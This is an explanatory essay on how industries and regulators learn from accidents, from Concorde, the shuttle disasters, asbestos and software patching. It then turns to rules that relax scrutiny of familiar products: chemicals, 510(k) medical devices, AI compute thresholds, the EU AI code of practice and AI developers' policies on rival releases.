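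Even companies that use the same equipment may act differently on the same knowledge. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France hadn't made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. Investigators blamed the crash on a strip of metal that burst a tyre, so the changes might not have prevented it.

Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, distinguish four ways in which an accident can lead to improvement. A company can analyse its own accidents, copy what others did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or obey new rules that regulators base on accidents across the industry. The last two don't depend on a company choosing to study its rivals' accidents. Aviation has strong versions of both, since investigators publish their findings and regulators can order every operator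 of an aircraft model to make a repair. An industry without such investigators and regulators would probably spread the lessons of accidents less well, however many it had.

### Columbia after Challenger

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had failed in the cold. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

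NASA knew about both hazards before they killed anyone. Engineers had seen O-ring damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they came to accept it, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". The design allowed no such damage, but when a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much. They then judged later damage against this new standard instead of the original one. No one had to break a rule or hide anything, and each safe return made the next exception easier to justify.

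The same thing happened with foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had photographs, although the design requirements allowed no debris. NASA had come to regard foam damage mainly as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Columbia launched about three months later, before NASA had dealt with the problem. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai attributes NASA's different responses to how the flights ended. Atlantis came home, so its mission counted as a success and led to little investigation. After Columbia was lost, investigators recommended 29 changes.

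NASA's record with foam was weak evidence of safety. Foam had come off that part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and the shuttle had returned each time. Even if each loss of foam had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, six flights would all return safely about 5% of the time. Managers could easily have mistaken luck for proof that the hazard was tolerable. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for better images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

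After Challenger, NASA reduced one known hazard by redesigning the booster joint, and the shuttle flew its next 87 missions without losing a crew. But the Board found that schedule pressure, a weak safety organisation and too little concern about unexpected damage had all returned by 2003. NASA had fixed the joint but had not permanently changed how it made decisions. This fits the estimate that the lessons of failure fade by 11% a year. At that rate, about 14% of them would have remained after 17 years, although one agency's history can't confirm the figure.

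Foam loss was also hard to prevent even when NASA gave it full attention. The agency spent two and a half years on the problem after Columbia, but the next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, shed another large piece. It missed the orbiter, and NASA delayed the following flight for about a year.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

People discovered the harm from asbestos in stages, and governments responded much later. David Gee and Morris Greenberg tell this history in *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001.

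| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1898 | A British factory inspector warned about the harmful effects of asbestos dust |
| 1906 | A French report described about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers |
| 1930 | A British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of long-term workers at one factory |
| 1931 | Britain required dust controls, but only in asbestos manufacturing |
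| 1955 | Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer |
| 1960 | Researchers linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in South Africa |
| 1969 | Britain tightened its controls |
| 1999 | Britain and the European Union adopted bans on the remaining uses |

By 1931 the British government had identified the hazard of asbestos, measured its effects in a factory and written rules to control it. The rules didn't cover the much larger number of people who installed asbestos or worked near it. Gee and Greenberg report only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, people used far more asbestos than they had when the first inspector complained.

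The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and the government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban 28 years earlier, in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented some 34,000 cases, almost two-thirds of the expected total.

Deaths from asbestos are a poor guide to how well current controls work, because mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear. In Great Britain it killed 153 people in 1968 and about 2,500 a year in the mid-2010s, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Most of those people had breathed the dust long before Britain banned asbestos. Deaths would continue for many years even if all exposure ended tomorrow, and if a government relaxed its controls, any increase in deaths might not appear for decades.

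The European Environment Agency chose its cases because early warnings had turned out to be right, so they can't show how often such warnings are right. In a second volume in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner partly addressed this problem by examining 88 supposed false alarms, and judged that only four were in fact false alarms. Their review is still not a full count of warnings, which would have to include those that everyone has forgotten.

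### When attackers read the fix

Unlike asbestos fibres, software flaws can become more dangerous when people publish information about them, because attackers read it as well as defenders. When a company releases a fix, called a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which code changed, work out what was wrong with it, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

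Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a secret flaw, and the few attackers who know about it break into 1 in 1,000 of them each month. That makes ten break-ins a month. The maker then publishes a patch, and half the organisations install it at once. But many more attackers now know about the flaw, and they break into 1 in 100 of the unpatched organisations each month, which makes 50 break-ins. The total doesn't return to ten until 90% of organisations have installed the patch. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how publishing a good control may increase harm before reducing it.

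Many organisations install patches slowly. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers had started 20% of breaches by exploiting software flaws, about a third more than the year before. It also found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in "edge devices", such as the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet, and completely fixed only about 54% of those flaws over the year.

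Attackers also exploit flaws before any patch exists, in what are called "zero-day" attacks. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had used. Attackers first exploited 97 of these (70%) before a patch was available. Another security company, VulnCheck, counted 432 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2025. Attackers had exploited about 32% of these on or before the day of disclosure. VulnCheck included old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to use, which probably explains much of the difference from Mandiant's figure.

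Neither company's percentages show whether known or unknown flaws do more harm, because both companies counted flaws rather than victims. A flaw counts as a zero-day even if attackers used it against three targets before a patch existed and 3,000 afterwards. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners reported in 2024 that attackers had first used most of 2023's most frequently exploited flaws as zero-days. But they said attackers have the most success with flaws within two years of disclosure, so a large part of the harm may come after everyone has had a chance to prevent it.

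The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and kept it secret for its own use, but in April somebody leaked the agency's method of exploiting it. The attackers used the flaw to spread a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital and health trusts in England, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. All the infected health organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

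### What separates the cases

Each of these hazards had a different combination of incentives and available controls.

| | Airline accidents | Shuttle foam | Asbestos | Published software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Passengers, crew and the airline | The crew | Workers and people near them, decades later | The user and often its customers |
| Control | Usually a repair or better training | No reliable way to stop foam loss | Dust control or substitutes | Usually a patch |
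| Main cost | Repairs and grounded aircraft | Delayed missions | Lost sales and costlier materials | Testing and interruptions |
| Enforcement | Outside regulator | Mostly NASA itself | Weak for decades | Strict for some users |
| Adversary who learns | Not usually | No | No | Yes |

An operator that cares only about money will adopt a control if its own savings, including any fines it avoids, exceed the cost. Suppose a control costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, so society would be better off if the operator adopted it. If customers or workers bear 90% of the harm, the operator saves only $500,000 and will do better by leaving the hazard alone. An expected fine of more than $500,000 would change its decision. More research on the hazard would change it only if the research led somebody to make the operator pay.

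This helps explain the difference between airlines and asbestos manufacturers. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane and often many customers, and people learn about it the same day. An asbestos manufacturer could sell its product for decades before most of the victims fell ill, and by then they might have trouble proving who was responsible. NASA is harder to explain, since it suffered greatly from each accident. Its managers knew that stopping to investigate the foam would cause a delay, while not investigating only risked a disaster they had come to think very unlikely.

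Enforcement can speed up repairs when a fix already exists. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline. The security-ratings company Bitsight reported in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet these deadlines. The requirement may not explain the whole difference, because agencies may differ from other organisations in other ways that affect how quickly they install patches. Deadlines can't do much about a hazard that nobody knows how to fix, as with shuttle foam.

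When a risk comes from an adversary, who can adapt, a control that works today may not work next year. Hot gas in a rocket booster doesn't adapt when engineers strengthen a joint, but attackers may move on to another flaw when a company patches one. The number of break-ins can therefore stay the same even though the company has fixed the flaw it discovered.

### Safer per use, more harm in total

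Most of the evidence that learning reduces harm concerns rates, such as accidents per departure, so it leaves out changes in exposure. Suppose a machine causes 10 accidents per million uses, and people use it a million times a year. Over the next decade, engineers cut the rate to 2 per million, while use grows to 10 million a year. Each use is five times safer, but yearly accidents have doubled from 10 to 20. Total accidents fall only if the rate falls by a larger factor than use grows.

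Driving in the United States became safer per mile between 1921 and 1972, but yearly deaths rose because Americans drove much more. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 24 to 4.3. Over the same period, driving increased about 23-fold, and yearly deaths rose from about 13,000 to almost 55,000.

The largest organisations can likewise have the lowest accident rates and the most accidents. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, the 12 largest airlines had 1.2 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, while 174 medium-sized regional airlines had 8.8. But the large airlines had about 44 events each over the 15 years, compared with about two for each regional airline. Which group seems to need more attention therefore depends on whether one looks at rates or totals.

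Passengers choosing a flight should care about the rate, since it measures how dangerous their own trip is, while a hospital deciding how many beds it needs should care about the total. For a regulator, the right comparison depends on what the extra use replaces. If people fly instead of driving the same distance, total deaths from travel may fall while deaths from flying rise. If they take trips they would not otherwise have taken, the additional deaths add to the total for all travel, and the regulator has to weigh them against the value of the trips.

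## Rules that ask less of familiar products

Regulators often ask less of a product because people already use it or something similar. These rules treat familiarity as evidence of safety. Chemicals and medical devices have had such rules for decades, so we can check how well familiarity predicted safety. Some AI rules now work similarly.

### Chemicals already on the market

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was stricter on new chemicals than on existing ones. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had 90 days to review it. About 62,000 chemicals already in use when the reviews began were exempt from this review. Before the EPA could require a company to test one of them, it needed evidence that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment.

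The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The EPA made its broadest attempt in 1989, when it banned most uses of asbestos, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later.

New chemicals got more attention but not necessarily more testing. The same audit found that only about 15% of companies' notices included any health or safety test results. For the rest, EPA scientists mostly predicted a chemical's effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure. So the agency also relied on resemblance for new chemicals, but it checked how close the resemblance was.

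European rules separated chemicals already on the market by September 1981 from newer ones. An official inventory listed 100,106 of these "existing" substances. Companies had to run safety tests on a newer substance once they sold as little as 10 kilograms of it a year. In a 2001 white paper, the European Commission estimated that existing substances made up more than 99% of the volume of chemicals on the market. By then, authorities had picked about 140 existing substances for a full risk assessment.

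Many "existing" chemicals were poorly understood. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on the roughly 3,000 chemicals that American companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found that 43% had no results from any of six basic types of toxicity test, and only 7% had results from all six. A European Commission study a year later found that 14% of Europe's high-volume chemicals had a full set of basic data and 21% had no data.

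Sometimes a company knew more than the regulator did. DuPont had used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon since the 1950s, so PFOA counted as an existing chemical. The EPA later alleged that DuPont had withheld evidence since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant woman to her unborn child, and in 2005 the company agreed to a $16.5 million settlement. By 2012, after people had been drinking water containing PFOA for decades, a panel of scientists appointed under a separate settlement had found probable links between the chemical and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

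Congress narrowed the distinction in 2016. The EPA now has to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority and reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can start making it. The agency found that all of the first ten existing chemicals it evaluated posed an unreasonable risk in at least some uses. It had chosen those ten because scientists were already worried about them, so we can't infer from them what share of the 62,000 are dangerous.

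The European Union went further with a law called REACH, which took effect in 2007. Companies must register any substance, old or new, that they make or import in amounts of at least one tonne a year, and supply safety data. They had until 2018 to finish registering the old ones. REACH also relaxed the rules for new substances, which previously had a testing threshold of 10 kilograms. The Commission wanted this partly because companies had kept using old, untested substances to avoid the cost of testing new ones, the effect Huber complained about.

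None of this shows that existing chemicals were more dangerous on average than new ones. Nobody had enough data to compare them, and that was the main problem with the exemption. A chemical's years on the market are evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed any harm. People notice quickly if a chemical burns their skin, but they may never connect a slightly higher rate of kidney cancer with their drinking water.

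### Devices cleared by resemblance

American law allows most medical devices that need a review onto the market because they are similar to a device already legally on sale. Under this route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, a manufacturer names an existing device, known as the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technological characteristics, that is usually enough. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Showing this usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

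The riskiest devices instead need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval application and 20 on a 510(k).

The first predicates were devices on sale before the law changed in 1976, and nobody had systematically reviewed their safety. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, pointed this out in 2011 and recommended replacing the 510(k) system because a finding of equivalence couldn't establish that a device was safe. It didn't claim that the devices in use were generally unsafe.

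*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious injury or death. The recalled device had come through the 510(k) route in 80 cases (71%) and had premarket approval in 21 (19%).

These percentages don't show that the 510(k) route is more dangerous, because far more devices go through it. If the FDA cleared fifty devices for every one it approved, for example, the approved devices would have a recall rate about 13 times higher. But that comparison would be unfair too, since devices that need premarket approval, such as artificial heart valves, are more likely to kill someone when they fail. The study shows that many devices with potentially fatal faults reached patients because they resembled older devices.

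Two later studies tested whether problems with a predicate predict problems with the device that follows it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had been through the FDA's most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a serious recall, 6.4 times the rate among matched devices without such a recall. Of the recalled devices that later served as predicates themselves, 48% led to at least one new device that also had a serious recall.

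The figure of 6.4 compares the predicates of recalled and unrecalled devices. It doesn't measure how often a device will fail if its predicate has failed, which is what a regulator wants to know. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It covers more than 35,000 devices that the FDA had cleared, about 11% of which were later recalled. Devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates were under recall when the manufacturer applied.

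A new device based on a recalled one may itself be recalled because it copied a faulty part, because it came from the same manufacturer's careless factory, or because regulators watched it more closely given its history. The studies can't fully separate these explanations. Whichever is right, resemblance to a device with a bad record is a warning sign, yet the law generally lets manufacturers use recalled devices as predicates.

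### Novel drugs and copied drugs

Evidence on new drugs is sometimes used to support the opposite view, that novelty itself deserves worry. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one significant safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 other safety announcements. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

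Even drugs that had passed clinical trials often had serious risks that took years to find. But the study had no comparison group of older drugs. Doctors also discover new dangers in drugs that have been on sale for decades, and without counting those, we can't say that novel drugs have more unexpected dangers than familiar ones.

A more informative result from the study is that drugs the FDA had approved through its accelerated route, which accepts less complete evidence of benefit, had about twice the rate of later safety events as the other drugs in the study. This fits the understanding view but isn't conclusive, because the accelerated route is for serious illnesses, and drugs for those may be more toxic anyway.

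Generic drugs show that resemblance can be good evidence if regulators measure the right thing. Since 1984, a company that copies a brand-name drug hasn't had to repeat the original clinical trials. It has to use the same active ingredient and show that the body absorbs nearly the same amount of it at nearly the same rate. Davit and colleagues (2009) reviewed 2,070 of these comparisons and found that the amount absorbed differed by less than 4% on average.

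Bioequivalence is a much stronger test than substantial equivalence. A drug's effects depend mostly on which chemical reaches the blood and how much of it, so two drugs that match on both should be about equally safe. Nobody has found a comparably simple measurement for hip implants, and finding one for AI models is even harder.

### How small differences add up

Suppose regulators accept a new device if it is no more than 5% riskier than its predicate, and manufacturers use the whole allowance every time. If each new device becomes the predicate for the next, the tenth successor is 63% riskier than the original (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although regulators never approved an increase of more than 5% at any step. After twenty successors, the increase would be 165%.

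Regulators would find it very hard to detect this gradual increase in harm by comparing each device with the one before it. If the original device harms 2% of patients, its first successor harms 2.1%, and a trial would need about 315,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The tenth successor harms about 3.3%, and a trial comparing it directly with the original would need only about 2,500 patients in each group.

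*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of a DePuy hip implant through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Around one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. The metal parts rubbed together and shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, whereas many of the earlier implants in its ancestry had different problems.

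A chain of products can also become safer over time, because engineers learn from earlier ones. If every successor were 5% safer than the last, the tenth would be 40% safer than the original. If small improvements and small faults were equally common, they would roughly cancel out. Safety is most likely to decline when a small loss of it helps manufacturers improve something else, such as cost or convenience.

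In 2018 the FDA said that almost 20% of 510(k) devices relied on a predicate (the older device used for comparison) that was more than ten years old, and it proposed to encourage manufacturers to choose newer ones. This would probably have made each comparison more relevant, since newer predicates use technology more like the new device's. But comparing each device with a recent predecessor doesn't limit how much devices can change over many generations. In 2023 the agency drafted guidance that advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

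The rules for generic drugs avoid the problem more simply. A generic is normally compared with the original brand-name drug and never with another generic, so errors don't accumulate from one copy to the next.

### AI models beyond those shown to be safe

*Frontier AI Regulation* considers a similar rule for AI. Regulators would identify the most capable general models shown to lack seriously dangerous capabilities, then regulate only models they expected to be more capable than those. The reasoning is that if a strong model can't help someone make a biological weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. The number of regulated models would shrink as people tested more of them and found them safe.

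This rule doesn't exempt a developer just for being behind. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations passes its tests, but the leader's next model, trained with 10^27, turns out to be able to help with a weapon. The safe reference stays at 10^26, so a developer that reaches 10^27 two years later still has to follow the rules, even though its model's dangers are well known by then.

The paper's main objection is that regulators may not be able to tell which model is weaker. One model may have used more computation and more data, while another has a better algorithm or better data, and those differences might be enough to make the second model dangerous. A regulator would have to separate the trivial differences from the risky ones, using information that is often secret and hard to interpret. An FDA reviewer has much the same problem with a device that uses new technology, but can usually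 see how the parts work.

The paper also raises a concern about models just below a threshold based on computation. A developer could publish such a model's parameters without oversight, and someone else could then train it past the threshold. The paper suggests some minimal requirements for publishing models whose training used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

The paper's proposed safety standards partly account for dangerous capabilities that tests miss. When testers find no severe risk but remain quite uncertain, the developer would monitor the model closely after release. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged after perhaps 12 months, the model could be classed as posing no severe risk. Developers would also repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, because users keep finding new ways to improve a model's performance.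 These standards would require evidence about a model's risks before it was treated as a familiar product, a condition the 62,000 American chemicals never had to meet.

### Fixed and moving compute thresholds

Most existing rules use compute thresholds, which are easier to apply because developers can estimate a model's computation before training it. Deciding how a threshold should change is difficult, and *Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

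| What changes | Reason to raise the threshold | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of models | Models above the line turn out to pose little risk | Models below the line turn out to be dangerous |
| Training algorithms | More small developers cross the line and bear its costs | The same computation produces a more capable model |
| Price of computation | More small developers cross the line | None |
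| Attackers and defences | Society gets better at preventing harm | Attackers become more numerous or capable |

Heim and Koessler's precautionary case for raising the threshold depends on what people learn about the models above it. If people learn that those models are dangerous, better understanding is a reason to keep the threshold where it is.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that when computation gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a threshold, but a model trained with a given amount of computation is as risky as before. Regulators who raise the threshold to spare these developers the cost of complying are therefore accepting more risk, though the savings may justify it.

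Better algorithms complicate rules based on training computation, because developers can reach the same capabilities with less of it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that algorithmic improvements in language models have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall sixteenfold in three years, to about 6 × 10^23, to keep covering models with the same capabilities. Heim and Koessler consider this the fastest a threshold might need to fall, since society may also get better at coping with those capabilities.

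A threshold that follows the frontier would rise instead. Kumar and Manning note that the computation used to train frontier models has been growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that started at 10^25 would reach between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 in three years. By then, the thresholds under the two policies would differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Since no single threshold can cover both dangerous capabilities and the newest ones for long, regulators need to decide which they are trying to cover.

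Kumar and Manning's forecasts indicate how much work regulators could face. They estimated how much computation the industry would have, how much of it would go into training models for release, and how developers would divide it between large and small models. Their median forecast was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, and that 81 would exceed 10^26.

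The median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest isn't directly comparable with 165, which counts every model above 10^25 released up to the end of 2028. The forecast for 10^25 rises from 117 to 165 during 2028, so the fixed threshold would capture about 48 new models that year, compared with about 15 for the moving one. That is still a large difference, but the ratio is about three, rather than the eleven obtained by dividing 165 by 15.

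The moving threshold would also soon exempt new models trained with as much computation as today's largest. If the largest training run grows four- or fivefold a year, such models would fall outside the rule in 17 to 20 months. A lagging developer could then release one without the full scrutiny that a model of the same size needed less than two years earlier.

All these forecasts are rough. The database behind them includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train, so the medians are probably too low. For the moving threshold, the 90% range for 2028 was 7 to 35 models. Not every model in the count would fall under European law, since some may be available only in China, for example, but companies that modify somebody else's model could add to the total.

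Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a good case for raising a compute threshold only after testing all models above it and finding no dangerous capabilities. It leaves open what regulators should do later, when smaller models develop dangerous capabilities too. A threshold helps regulators notice when a danger arrives, but it isn't necessarily the right tool for dealing with the danger afterwards.

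For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. The experts were divided about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that computation alone shouldn't determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has both a fixed threshold and a moving one. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so that threshold rises as those models improve.

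In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed when writing it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. They asked the European Commission to update the threshold to match the definition, or to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. They also suggested it could announce that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

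That last suggestion would almost put the claim about lagging developers into law. If several older models can already help with cyberattacks, the risk is arguably no longer specific to the frontier, so these rules might not require a developer to address it. Yet the risk could have grown because more people had access to the capability.

The Commission can change the threshold itself. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission had not committed to one.

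The code already gives companies some relief for familiar models. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, and the model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
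2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences, for example in design or safeguards, that the developer could expect to increase the risk materially, and no other good reason to think it has increased.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk, and its developer needn't publish a summary of its safety report. This could save considerable work. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most systemic risks, and it names four risks that every developer must consider. At 80 days a model (20 for each risk), evaluating the 48 new models forecast for 2028 would occupy about 17 teams all year, compared with five teams for 15 models.

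The code protects better than the 510(k) system against long chains of small differences. A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment process, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that skipped parts of the process because it resembled another doesn't appear to qualify, so a developer would have to keep comparing its models with one that somebody had fully assessed. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

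The code makes an exception for older models. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. American law made a similar but larger exception for existing chemicals. The exception for models should matter less over time, because developers will want to release models more capable than any from before July 2025.

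The code also requires the developer to know the reference model well. The developer may use one of its own models, or another company's if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. Most lagging developers don't have this information about a leader's closed model, so they can't avoid the extra scrutiny by pointing out that that model seems similar to theirs and has caused no disasters.

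The weakest part is probably the reliance on quick benchmarks, since two models with equal scores may behave differently when users give them better tools. The code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information, but lets the developer decide how wide.

### When a rival has released something similar

Developers have written another kind of exemption into their own safety policies. They reason that if a rival has already released a dangerous model, a second one adds little risk, so its developer can use weaker safeguards.

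OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The company would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed and judging that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

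Anthropic's March 2025 policy contained a similar clause. If another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's February 2025 framework included the comparison in its thresholds, which depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google DeepMind said in the same month that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

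It is sometimes reasonable for rules to ask less of a product when similar ones are already available. If anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for an attack, a second company that blocks the same instructions may inconvenience honest users and stop hardly any attackers. Similarly, the EU code exempts developers from its security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters are publicly available, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

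But the argument can also lead every company to remove a safeguard that would work if they all kept it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and 1,000 people want to misuse them. If only one company has safeguards, 950 of these people switch to the other model and 50 give up, so each company can truthfully say that its safeguards alone stop just 5% of the misuse. If both companies have safeguards that work perfectly, nobody succeeds. The second company's safeguards therefore stop the remaining 950 people.

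The company's choice of baseline also matters. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each adds 5% to the total risk at the time of its release. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the total by 63%, as in the chain of medical devices. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk would prevent this only if the company measured the increase from a fixed starting point, rather than from the level of risk after its rivals' latest releases.

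## Leading and lagging AI developers

The case for worrying more about leading AI developers than lagging ones depends largely on how capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues explain this spread with a model based on the falling cost of training. In 2017, training a program to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips had become cheaper and researchers had found algorithms that needed less computation.

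### How capabilities spread

In the formal version of the model, Pilz and colleagues treat performance as the result of two conversions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into computation and depends on the price of hardware. The function f_a converts computation into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, any given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Through the performance effect, any given budget also buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level.

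They cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halved, every nine months, the computation needed to classify images. If both rates applied to a general AI model that cost $100 million, the cost of matching it would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

| Years after the leader's first model | Cost of matching that model | What the leader's $100 million buys, at the original prices |
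|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million | $356 million |
| 2 | $7.9 million | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $4.5 billion |

A lagging developer with $10 million to spend would match the leader's first model after about 22 months. By then the leader could train a model that would originally have cost $1 billion. As long as this continues, the leader will reach each new capability, including the dangerous ones, before the lagging developer does.

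But a developer can train a model with a dangerous capability and not notice. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may go undiscovered until many people have access to the model. A lagging developer may then reproduce a dangerous capability that the leader never found, in which case the risk is still unknown even though the leader's model already had the capability.

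### What the interval allows

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". During this period, governments can require leading developers to share what they have found and restrict other things an attacker would need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders can also use the leader's model before attackers have anything as good. How much this helps depends on the danger. Even with a very capable protein model, defenders may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

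Software security provides a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The defenders therefore had a head start of about four months, which is long enough to find many flaws but not for every organisation to install the fixes.

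The interval before other developers catch up can also end badly when the leader behaves responsibly. If a leading developer decides that a model is uncontrollable and doesn't deploy it, falling costs still bring the same model within reach of other developers. One of them may eventually deploy it, perhaps without having seen the leader's reasons for holding back, and become the first to expose the public to the danger.

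### Where the model fails

The simplest version of the model assumes that developers' budgets stay constant, that they benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that they can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when each assumption is false.

Some of the changes help the leaders. Leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers also keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI published details of the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

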